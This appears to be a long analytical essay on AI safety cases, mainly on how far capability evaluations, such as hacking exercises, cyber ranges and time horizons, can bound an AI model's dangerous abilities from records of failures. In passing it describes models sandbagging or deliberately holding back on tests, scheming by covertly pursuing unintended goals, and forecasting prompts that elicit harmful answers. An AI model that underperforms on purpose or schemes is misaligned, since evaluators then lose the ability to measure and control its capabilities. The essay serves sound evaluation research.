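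The proxy tasks here are two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as ones on which performance is "correlated" with the harmful capability, but they call the tasks adequate only if a score below the threshold "implies" that the risk model is of no concern. Even a high correlation does not establish this. Suppose 100 AI models take the exercises and 50 pass. If 45 of those that pass could carry out the real attack, and so could 5 of those that fail, the correlation is 0.8, yet one in ten of the models that fail is dangerous.

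*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen the correlation. Researchers would rate tasks on several dimensions to measure their similarity, then check whether scores on a proxy predict scores on other similar tasks. This is a sensible way to test whether a proxy is representative, but it can't establish that the proxy is necessary.

Evaluators set the thresholds by estimating how a non-expert and an apprentice would score on the same exercises using only internet search. The model must not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level. A model can therefore stay under the threshold while solving some exercises. If apprentices score 20%, the model that scored 3% is well below them, although it solves one exercise about half the time. That model can't be judged safe for failing a necessary step, because it has performed the supposedly necessary step. The case for its safety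 rests instead on a comparison of averages, which depends on the choice of exercises. The wider standard error of 2.4 points makes little difference if apprentices score 20%, but it would leave the comparison in doubt if they scored 7%.

Finally, the developer runs the evaluation. It may let the model work alone, let a person guide it, or compare people with and without the model's help. The developer must also show that it used better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning to draw out the model's full ability, and that the model was not *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming.

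| Step | Kind of inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From the objective to the easiest risk models | Relative ease | Attacks have the same order of difficulty for the model as for the experts who ranked them |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks ("implies") | Necessity | Every route to the harm requires the tested skill |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks ("correlated") | Representativeness | Proxy scores predict success at realistic attacks |
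| From proxy tasks to thresholds | Representativeness | The people tested resemble real attackers |
| From thresholds to results | Measurement of the tested tasks | Thorough elicitation and enough attempts |

Goemans and colleagues list many of the template's weaknesses, including that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model performs poorly on. In the running example, a developer could drop the two exercises that the model sometimes solves and report 900 failures on the other 18. How much this weakens the argument depends on what the developer claims about the exercises. If the developer claims that an exercise is necessary, an outside expert can look for an attack that avoids it. If the developer claims only that the suite is representative, the expert would need to know what was left out. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the tasks.

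They also warn that scores on separate suites may miss what a model can do when it combines skills, that governments may keep some attack methods secret, and that a hostile state may have better training data than the evaluator. Their claims are also binary, so a claim with some support counts as true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses this last problem for a cyber inability argument with Assurance 2.0, an engineering framework that can express belief in a claim as a probability. If an argument needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only 77%.

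### What a necessary step can bound

Write H for the event that a single try causes the harm, and S for success at some step, such as gaining administrator rights on the target's network. If every route to the harm includes S, then H can't happen without S, so

P(H) ≤ P(S).

The evaluator can't measure P(S) directly, because S happens on real targets, and has to use a test version of the step. Write p_T for the success probability on the test version and u for an upper bound on p_T from the test results. If the test version is no harder than the real step,

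P(H) ≤ P(S) ≤ p_T ≤ u.

Only the last inequality is statistical, and it concerns a task that the evaluator ran. About 300 straight failures give a u of 1% at 95% confidence. The chance of harm per try is then at most 1%, however easy the rest of the attack is. This limit gives much less assurance against persistent attackers, since a 1% chance per try becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent tries. One success may also be reusable, since a flaw in popular software can give access to a thousand networks.

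The bound holds only if every route to the dangerous task includes S. *Declare and Justify* (2024) states this as an assumption that evaluators should defend openly, and warns that an unanticipated route would undermine the argument. The assumption is harder to defend for AI systems acting on their own, which might exploit methods that no human would think of. Someone other than the model could also perform S. For example, criminals sell access to networks they have already broken into, so a buyer could skip the break-in and use the model for everything after it. The test therefore has to cover everyone who might perform S, including a person working with the model.

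The test must be no harder than the real step for every real target, so the wider population of tasks matters again. Some hospital may run software so old that gaining administrator rights there is easier than in the exercise. An evaluator can allow for this by making the exercise easier than any plausible target, for example by supplying the source code, pointing to the flaw and switching off the defences. But extra material can also make the exercise harder. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam and found that red herrings did the most damage on problems that the models themselves rated as easy.

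Elicitation matters because p_T has to be the success probability with an attacker's set-up. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on memory-overflow flaws about fourteenfold, and the same increase would raise a 1% success rate to about 14%. *Safety Cases* recommends fine-tuning a model on demonstrations of the proxy tasks to reveal hidden ability, but says that researchers don't yet understand the method's assumptions well.

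### How extra routes loosen the bound

Often no single step is part of every route to harm. An attacker might get into a network by exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee or guessing passwords. Suppose the evaluator has an upper bound on harm for each method. The overall bound is the largest of the three if the attacker picks one method per try, and their sum if the attacker tries them all.

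| Ways into the network | Bound for the latest addition | One way per try | Every way in each try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| + tricking an employee | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| + guessing passwords | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| + a way that nobody tested | None | 100% | 100% |

Combining the bounds also lowers statistical confidence. If each of the three tested bounds has 95% confidence, the evaluator can be only 85% confident that all three hold.

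The last row is too pessimistic if attackers seldom use unlisted routes. Suppose 95% of attempts go through the software flaw and 5% go through untested routes. The bound is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Ten times as much testing might cut the 1% to 0.1%, but the total would still be 5.1% because the extra tests don't cover the other routes. Finding a step that all the routes share would be more useful. If attackers still need administrator rights after getting in, and the tests bound success at that step at 2%, the bound on harm is 2% for every route.

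An attack with several necessary steps can be much less likely to succeed than its hardest step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that every tactic in a modelled attack is necessary, so it multiplies the chance of each tactic given that the previous one succeeded. Evaluators usually test the steps separately, however, and multiplying those rates assumes that success at each step is independent of the others. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 30% of the time, independence would give an overall rate of 0.8%. But if the same 30% of targets are weak at every step, the model could complete the whole attack 30% of the time. Separate tests therefore support only an upper limit of 30%.

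### A necessity claim under outside review

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. If both are necessary, a developer has to show only that the model lacks one.

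*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of the argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the argument's clarity but found counter-examples to its claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change had passed ordinary checks without anyone hiding anything.

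Both were accidents, and a model that meant to cause harm might have to hide its intentions. But both examples show that one plausible-looking mistake in the right place can be enough, and disguising sabotage as a mistake takes much less skill than a long covert campaign.

The reviewers also judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They judged the two corresponding claims about situational awareness the same way. A necessity argument is supposed to justify inferring from failure on the tested tasks that the model lacks the ability in deployment, but the reviewers found the necessity claim itself poorly supported here.

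### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

The argument from ease holds only if tasks have the same order of difficulty for the model as for the people who rank them. NIST estimated how difficult GPQA-Diamond questions were for 22 models and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The median difficulty was nearly the same for questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions difficult, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. The labels also cover a narrow range, because even hard undergraduate questions are difficult, and a wider range might show a stronger relationship.

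On average, models tend to do worse on harder tasks. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a set of planning problems in Bangla, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell from 96% on easy problems to 69% on hard ones. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), average accuracy on French trivia fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has similarly found that models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

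The argument needs more than an average trend, because a single untested task that breaks the trend could be the dangerous one. On the trivia topics where models scored lowest, they stayed near chance at every difficulty level, while people's scores declined gradually from beginner to expert questions. A model could therefore fail a beginner's question on one topic and answer an expert's question on another.

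Recent exceptions can be extreme. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave models visual puzzles such as counting separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa" in word puzzles, but models missed them more than 92% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026) that all three human judgments got wrong. Even in that study, model accuracy generally rose with the number of correct human judgments.

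*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes tedious but easy problems that the leading models of its time, including OpenAI's o1, failed to solve when the problems were long enough. Older evidence like this needs more care because newer models may well solve many of these problems.

For a hacking test, the worrying case is a model that fails the easy exercises but succeeds at harder attacks. Suppose a beginner's exercise hides its flag in a picture. A model with poor vision fails it, and the evaluator concludes that the model can't hack. But real attackers can give the model a text-only target, where its poor vision doesn't matter.

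Ranking the tasks by another model's results may not solve the problem. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of about 100 software-engineering tasks, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT ahead on six. Using a model's own difficulty ratings is not much better. In the economics exam, models could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings were barely related to their success.

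Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, predicted human difficulty labels from the internal activity of 60 models, with a correlation of about 0.88 on competition mathematics. But models still often fail problems that seem simpler than others they solve, so a model's internal activity can evidently track how hard problems are for people even when its own successes and failures don't.

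If the difficulty ranking is unrelated to which tasks the model can solve, testing the easiest tasks amounts to sampling at random. The slightly better model in the earlier example scored 5% by solving two of the 20 exercises half the time. An evaluator who tested only the five "easiest" would miss both solvable exercises 55% of the time. In those cases, the evaluator would report 250 failures and infer that the model could not solve the other 15 exercises either. A better ranking would reduce that risk, but nobody knows how much better than random the rankings of hacking tasks are. None of the evidence above comes from attacks on computer systems, and security specialists may rank those more reliably than question writers rank science questions.

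The order of difficulty is much safer to assume when the harder task contains the easier one. Finding and exploiting a flaw includes exploiting it, so a model that can't exploit a flaw whose location it already knows shouldn't be able to do both. This is a necessity argument, and the conditions for necessity apply to it. By contrast, "attacking a small clinic is easier than attacking a power company" is an empirical claim, because the two attacks may need different skills. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also depends on an empirical order when it represents a model's ability by the hardest benchmark task the model can complete.

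### Objections from safety engineers

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI safety cases had borrowed the name from engineering but left out much of the method. They object mainly to safety cases that developers start when a model is ready for release. They point out that aviation engineers base their safety argument on design decisions made throughout development as well as on tests, such as firing birds at an engine, and don't consider test flights without a crash sufficient. A developer who bases an AI safety case on evaluations is, in effect, reporting that it looked for problems and didn't find any.

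They want developers to identify hazards first, then reduce them and record the remaining risks, from early design until the system goes out of use. Their sketch includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They warn that without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

This criticism affects how far test results generalise. If a developer removed material on weapons from a model's training data, that helps explain why the model fails the tests and gives a reason to expect it to fail related tasks that nobody ran. Without such an explanation, a list of failures is weaker evidence about untested tasks. The way a model was developed can also count against a claim that it lacks an ability. The DeepMind case relies on the absence of certain abilities, but Barrett and colleagues note that developers are actively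 building some of them because they make products more useful.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the Goemans template because it claims that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and offers evidence for this, but no argument that the evidence is sufficient. The fault is substantive as well as notational, because monitoring and emergency plans might limit the damage from a novel attack but do not show whether the model could carry one out. The template therefore has no inability argument for the attacks that are hardest to foresee.

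Goemans and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they answered part of the criticism in advance by limiting their template to deployment decisions, calling it a proof of concept and including plans for revising the case after release. The AI Security Institute added that a full safety case would also have to cover matters such as organisational culture and staff training. These qualifications are fair, but a developer who used the template alone to justify a release would still face the objection.

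Later work is somewhat closer to the engineers' approach. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that engineers commonly list hazards and routes to harm first, and that a scheming inability argument alone did not start with such a list. Its complete example, a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, adds a breakdown by route and further controls. With the routes listed, a reviewer can check whether each one requires the step that the model failed.

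## What a run of failures shows about the average task and about the easiest one

A developer can use a list of routes to harm to choose which skills to test, but the tests still have to support a numerical claim. For one necessary step, about 300 straight failures put the success rate below 1%. When the failures are spread over many tasks, the number they support depends on whether the claim is about the average task, the share of tasks the model can solve at all, or the easiest task an attacker could find.

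Suppose the model fails all 50 attempts at each of the 20 hacking exercises. At 95% confidence, these 1,000 failures show that its average success probability on the 20 exercises is at most 0.3%, and that its success probability on the easiest one is at most 5.8%. If the exercises are a random sample, its average success probability over the population they were drawn from is at most 13.9%, also at 95% confidence. If the true value were above any one of these bounds, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. The bounds assume that attempts at the same exercise are independent and that the set-up stays the same.

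### Deriving the three bounds

If the model had the same success probability p on every attempt, the chance of 1,000 failures would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of operations. After n operations without a given complication, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

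The exercises probably differ in difficulty, but this can only make the 0.3% too cautious. With different probabilities p_1 to p_20, the chance of a record with no successes is the product of the twenty terms (1 − p_i)^50. This equals the geometric mean of the numbers 1 − p_i, raised to the power 1,000. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, which here is 1 − p̄, so

P(no success) ≤ (1 − p̄)^1000.

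If the average p̄ is above 0.3%, the right-hand side is below 5%, and so is the chance of a clean record, however the model's ability is spread over the exercises. For example, a model with a 6% chance of success on one exercise and none on the others averages 0.3% and has a 4.5% chance of a clean record. A model with a 0.3% chance on every exercise has a 5.0% chance of a clean record. This is a special case of a result Hoeffding (1956) proved in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. The argument requires the same number of attempts at each exercise. Otherwise the bound applies to an average weighted by the number of attempts.

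For a single exercise, 50 failures give an upper bound of 5.8% on the success probability, because 0.942^50 is about 5%. If all 20 exercises produce only failures, the same bound applies to the easiest one, with no correction for the fact that any of the 20 could be the easiest. Suppose the easiest exercise has a success probability above 5.8%. The evaluator will wrongly claim otherwise only if every attempt at all 20 exercises fails. That requires 50 failures on the easiest one, which has less than a 5% chance, and also requiring failures on the other 19 can only make the outcome less likely. A Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for looking at several exercises, would divide the 5% by 20 and unnecessarily raise the bound to 11.3%.

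The correction is needed if the evaluator picks out the exercises with no successes after seeing the results. The model that scored 3% failed every attempt at 18 exercises, but reporting a 5.8% bound for those 18 without the correction would be a mistake. Even if all 20 exercises had success probabilities of 5.8%, the model would fail every attempt on one or more of them 64% of the time.

The population average needs a different argument. Draw an exercise at random and let the model try it m times. If its success probability is p, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^m, which is never more than 1 − p. Averaged over the population, the chance of m failures is therefore at most 1 − μ, where μ is the population average. For 20 exercises drawn independently,

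P(no success) ≤ (1 − μ)^20,

and this falls below 5% once μ is above 13.9%.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of attempts per exercise, and no calculation could use that number to tighten it without a further assumption. In the worst case, the model always solves 13.9% of the exercises in the population and never solves the rest. A random sample of 20 then misses all the solvable ones 5% of the time. When that happens, the evaluator sees only failures, however many attempts the model gets at each exercise. For the company's bank of 40 exercises, with 20 drawn at random, the bound is lower, at about 10%.

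The same formulas give the number of tests an evaluator needs, provided that every attempt fails.

| Upper bound wanted | Average of the 20 tested: attempts at each | Easiest of the 20 tested: attempts at each | Population average: exercises to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 15 | 299 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 2,995 | 2,995 |

The numbers in the last two columns are the same, but building 299 new exercises costs far more than running an existing one 299 times. One attempt at each new exercise is enough for the population bound. For a bound of 0.1%, the evaluator would need 2,995 exercises, about 25 times as many as the safety institutes used in their joint testing.

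### What assumptions about difficulty would buy

The worst case, in which a model always or never succeeds on a given exercise, is extreme, and an evaluator who could rule it out would get a tighter upper bound. One common assumption is that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with parameters a and b. The average is then a/(a + b), the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1/(a + b + 1), and the chance that m attempts at a random exercise all fail is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to m − 1. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the population average after no success on 20 exercises.

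| Assumed ICC | 5 attempts at each | 50 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.74 | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.95 | 12.7% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

An evaluator who knew that the ICC was 0.30 could claim an average success rate of at most 1.9%, instead of at most 13.9%. But the evaluator can't tell from a record of only failures whether the ICC is 0.30. Suppose that in one population of exercises the model always solves one in 100 and never solves the rest, and that in another it has a 0.02% chance of solving each exercise on each attempt. In both populations, 50 attempts at a random exercise all fail about 99% of the time, so all attempts at 20 random exercises fail about 82% of the time. The record therefore fits both populations equally well, although their average success rates are 1% and 0.02%. The evaluator could use an ICC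 measured on earlier models, but it may not fit the new one.

A Bayesian analysis has a version of the same problem, because it starts from a prior, the beliefs held before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express no opinion can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never occurred. In the always-or-never case, after 20 failed exercises, the expected share of solvable exercises is 4.5% under a prior that treats every share as equally likely and 2.4% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice.

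The share of exercises that the model can solve at all is even harder to bound. If "can solve" includes a one-in-a-million chance, the model may be able to solve every exercise in the population and still produce 1,000 failures, so the evaluator has to set a minimum success rate. If an exercise counts as solvable only when the model succeeds in at least 5.8% of attempts, 50 attempts would reveal a solvable exercise at least 95% of the time, and the bound on the share is 14.6%. With a minimum of 1%, the bound rises to 35%, and with a minimum of 0.1%, the 1,000 failures give no bound. More attempts at each exercise do help here, and with 5,000 the bound for a minimum of 0.1% would be 14.0%.

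### Attackers who retry or choose the target

The average success rate is the right measure for some threats. If criminals try 10,000 randomly chosen systems once each and the average success rate is 1%, they will break into about 100, however the successes are distributed across systems. The average is not enough when an attacker can keep trying to get into one particular network, or will settle for any hospital and can look for the easiest one to break into.

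A clean record gives much less reassurance if an attacker can retry. After 50 failures at an exercise, the evaluator can't rule out a success probability of 5.8% per attempt, because 50 attempts at that probability would all fail 5% of the time. An attacker with that probability who also makes 50 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. To show that an attacker making 50 attempts at the easiest exercise would succeed at least once no more than 5% of the time, the evaluator would need 2,921 failures at each exercise, or about 58,000 in all.

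These figures assume that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. In practice, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert a defender. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies multi-step campaigns and finds that a record without successes bounds the risk of a whole campaign "only through a model of what failures cost". An evaluator who wants to count the defender's alarms as reducing the risk has to include them explicitly in the argument.

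If an attacker is willing to retry many times, a population of exercises with a lower average success rate can be more dangerous than one with a higher average. In the two populations above, the model's average success rate was 1% in the first and 0.02% in the second. Given 5,000 attempts at each exercise, it would still solve only 1% of the exercises in the first population, but 63% of those in the second.

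How fast success grows with retries depends on how many tasks have very small success probabilities. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the share of tasks that a model solves within k attempts as 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where p is a task's success probability per attempt and E is the average over tasks. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the share still unsolved shrinks roughly as k^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this kind of power-law growth requires such a concentration of tasks near zero. A hundred times as many attempts would leave 10% as many tasks unsolved if α is 0.5, and 63% as many if α is 0.1. An evaluator who has seen no successes can't estimate α, and so can't tell which of these an attacker would face.

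Choosing among targets has a similar effect. A model that fails all 299 sampled exercises could still have an average success rate of 1% across the population, and at that rate an attacker who tried 100 random targets would probably get into at least one. The 5.8% bound for the easiest exercise applies only to the 20 exercises in the test. A bound on the average doesn't limit the success probability for the easiest target in the population, because one target that the model always breaks into barely changes the average of thousands.

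### Operational profiles in software reliability

Engineers who certify safety-critical software also have to interpret long runs without a bad event, which for them is a software failure and in a capability test is a success by the model. They usually state reliability for an *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing alone can show. Civil aircraft were subject to a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

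t₀/(t₀ + t).

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. An observer would need to watch it run for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years, to give it an even chance of running for another billion. By the same formula, applied roughly to attempts instead of hours, a model that has failed 50 times at an exercise has an even chance of at least one success in the next 50 attempts, and a 90% chance in the next 450.

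Littlewood and Strigini attributed the difficulty to a "paucity of evidence" that better statistics could not overcome. An observer who tested software for only a thousand hours would essentially have to believe in its reliability beforehand to conclude that it had an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. One solution was to design the surrounding system so that the software did not need to be so reliable. UK guidelines for nuclear power, for example, never let an assessor assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The equivalent for a dangerous capability would be to rely on safeguards and defences as well as on the model's inability.

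They also set aside whether the tests represented operational use, the question on which an attacker makes the most difference. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what happens when the operational profile changes. They applied this to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At the Sizewell B power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that the software fails on at most one demand in 1,000.

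If the software passes n_i tests on each class of demand i, all the sets of failure probabilities q_i that satisfy

∏(1 − q_i)^(n_i) ≥ 0.05

form a 95% confidence region. For any operational profile, the highest overall failure probability within this region is a valid bound. In the hacking example, equal use of the 20 exercises gives 0.3%, and exclusive use of one gives 5.8%. Because both bounds come from the same region, the evaluator can claim them together without losing any confidence.

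When a class is more common in use than it was in testing, the bound grows by a factor of up to its share in use divided by its share in testing. In one example, the software passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only six are in the rarest class. If each class is as common in use as in the tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4.0%. Adding 300 tests in that class would lower it to 0.22%.

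An attacker can choose targets that suit the model's strengths, whereas a reactor's emergencies aren't chosen to exploit the software's weaknesses. Each exercise made up 5% of the hacking test, and an attacker who concentrates on one raises its share to 100%. This 20-fold increase explains the gap between 0.3% and 5.8%, apart from a small approximation. If an attacker might choose any of the tested exercises, the evaluator has to test each one as though it were the only one, so adding more exercises doesn't reduce the number of attempts each needs.

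Recent work applies operational profiles to AI systems, but the methods require knowing the distribution of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) re-weights existing test results to match a modelled distribution of real conditions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the total probability of failure types that testers haven't yet seen. The paper tests the method on samples from 4,961 recorded sessions, where the true probability can be calculated. A company could apply such methods to its ordinary customers because it logs what they do. Logs are a much weaker guide to attackers, who change their behaviour when they find something that works.

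A run with no successes is also a reason to doubt that the attempts were independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse an engineer who suspects that one test result influences the next. In some scenarios, the engineer is less confident in software that passes every test than in software that fails a few, because strongly linked tests would also produce an unbroken run of passes. Similarly, in a hacking test, a broken network connection or a model that refuses every request could produce 1,000 failures. A few successes on easy control exercises would rule out the broken connection, but not a model that deliberately holds back on the harder ones.

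### Forecasting the easiest task from partial successes

If an attacker will find the easiest task, an evaluator could try to predict how easy it will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with prompts. A model may refuse a dangerous request during a small test and still comply with one of the billions of prompts that users send after release. Each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the per-task success probability, with prompts as the tasks.

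Jones and colleagues study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, predicts this for many distributions but not all. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

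A simplified example with two points shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the most effective prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the most effective in 1,000 has one of 1%. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from −6.9 to −4.6, so its absolute value shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the most effective prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the most effective in 100,000 about 13%.

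In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Anthropic models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error fell to a factor of 16 to 29. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler one did so 72% of the time.

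An error of that size is tolerable in an early warning, but the forecast is not a confidence bound. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements. Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while real deployments can be millions of times larger. Because the line depends on ten prompts, one unusual prompt can tilt it.

The greater obstacle for an inability argument is that the method needs elicitation probabilities above zero. In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues got them by calculating the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence, which is above zero even if the model never writes it. A break-in can succeed in too many ways, over hundreds of steps, for an evaluator to calculate its probability like this. Jones and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, with 100 responses to each prompt, or 500 where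 fewer than ten prompts had produced any harmful response. The forecasts were then right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed 50%. But if a model fails all 1,000 attempts across 20 hacking exercises, all 20 estimates are zero and the evaluator can't fit a line to them.

Partial successes could supply some of the missing information. If an attack has four stages and the model completes each stage 10% of the time once it has completed the previous one, it completes the whole attack about once in 10,000 attempts, so 1,000 full attempts would probably all fail. An evaluator could estimate all four rates from a few hundred attempts by starting the model at each stage in turn. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* traces this technique, called multilevel splitting, to work published in 1951. The starting points have to resemble the states the model would reach by itself, because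 a tidy network prepared by an engineer may be easier to exploit than one the model has half broken into.

Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. A real attacker who sees a prompt almost work will write variations on it, and so find effective prompts much sooner than random sampling would.

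## How recent capability reports generalise from their tasks

Evaluators of the strongest AI models now seldom see an unbroken run of failures like the 1,000 in the hacking example. Most of the main public reports of 2026 record successes, and the reports generalise from those successes in different ways. Some published error bars cover only the tasks tested, some also cover similar tasks, and several important claims have no error bar.

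### Two simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack instead of a single exercise. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, covers a range called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

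AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also finished the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower". The last column of the table gives exact 95% intervals for the chance of finishing on a single attempt, assuming that the attempts are independent.

| Model | Range | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
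| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

If the model's true success probability were 7%, it would succeed three or more times in ten attempts about 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. This interval is very wide, but 3 of 10 is still strong evidence that the model can complete this attack. With a true probability of 1%, three or more successes would occur in about one test in 9,000. Even at 7%, an attacker who could make 50 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

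As evidence about ranges in general, the ten attempts are a sample of one, so they provide no estimate of the variance between ranges. If AISI had drawn the range at random, and the model could finish only 5% of all such ranges, there would be a 5% chance of drawing one it could finish. One finished range therefore supports a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the share of ranges that the model can finish at all, and more attempts at the same range would not raise it. Finishing both ranges raises the bound to 22%.

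AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview "is at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. If this means some such systems, finishing one range is enough to establish it, and no error bar is necessary. If it means such systems generally, the April evidence was mixed. The model had failed to finish Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs physical equipment, and had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. This failure shows that the model could get stuck in a second undefended network, though, as AISI rightly said, it doesn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment.

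The results on The Last Ones are also weak evidence that the newer version is better. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, their success counts over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more about 26% of the time. The Cooling Tower result shows that the newer version can finish that range, but the April version might also have finished it with more attempts.

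The error bands on AISI's charts show the lowest and highest number of steps completed in any run. Each band describes the runs on one range, and it tends to widen with more runs. If results are normally distributed, a band from 15 runs is on average about 50% wider than a band from five. For three older models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million *tokens*, the units of text a model processes, but only five beyond that. Their bands should therefore narrow by about a third at that point, even if the models' results are no more consistent.

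An error band of this kind can't account for the differences between the ranges and real networks. The ranges have no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty for the model. AISI says it therefore can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* comes much closer to a population claim in the statistical sense. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve of the form

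success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

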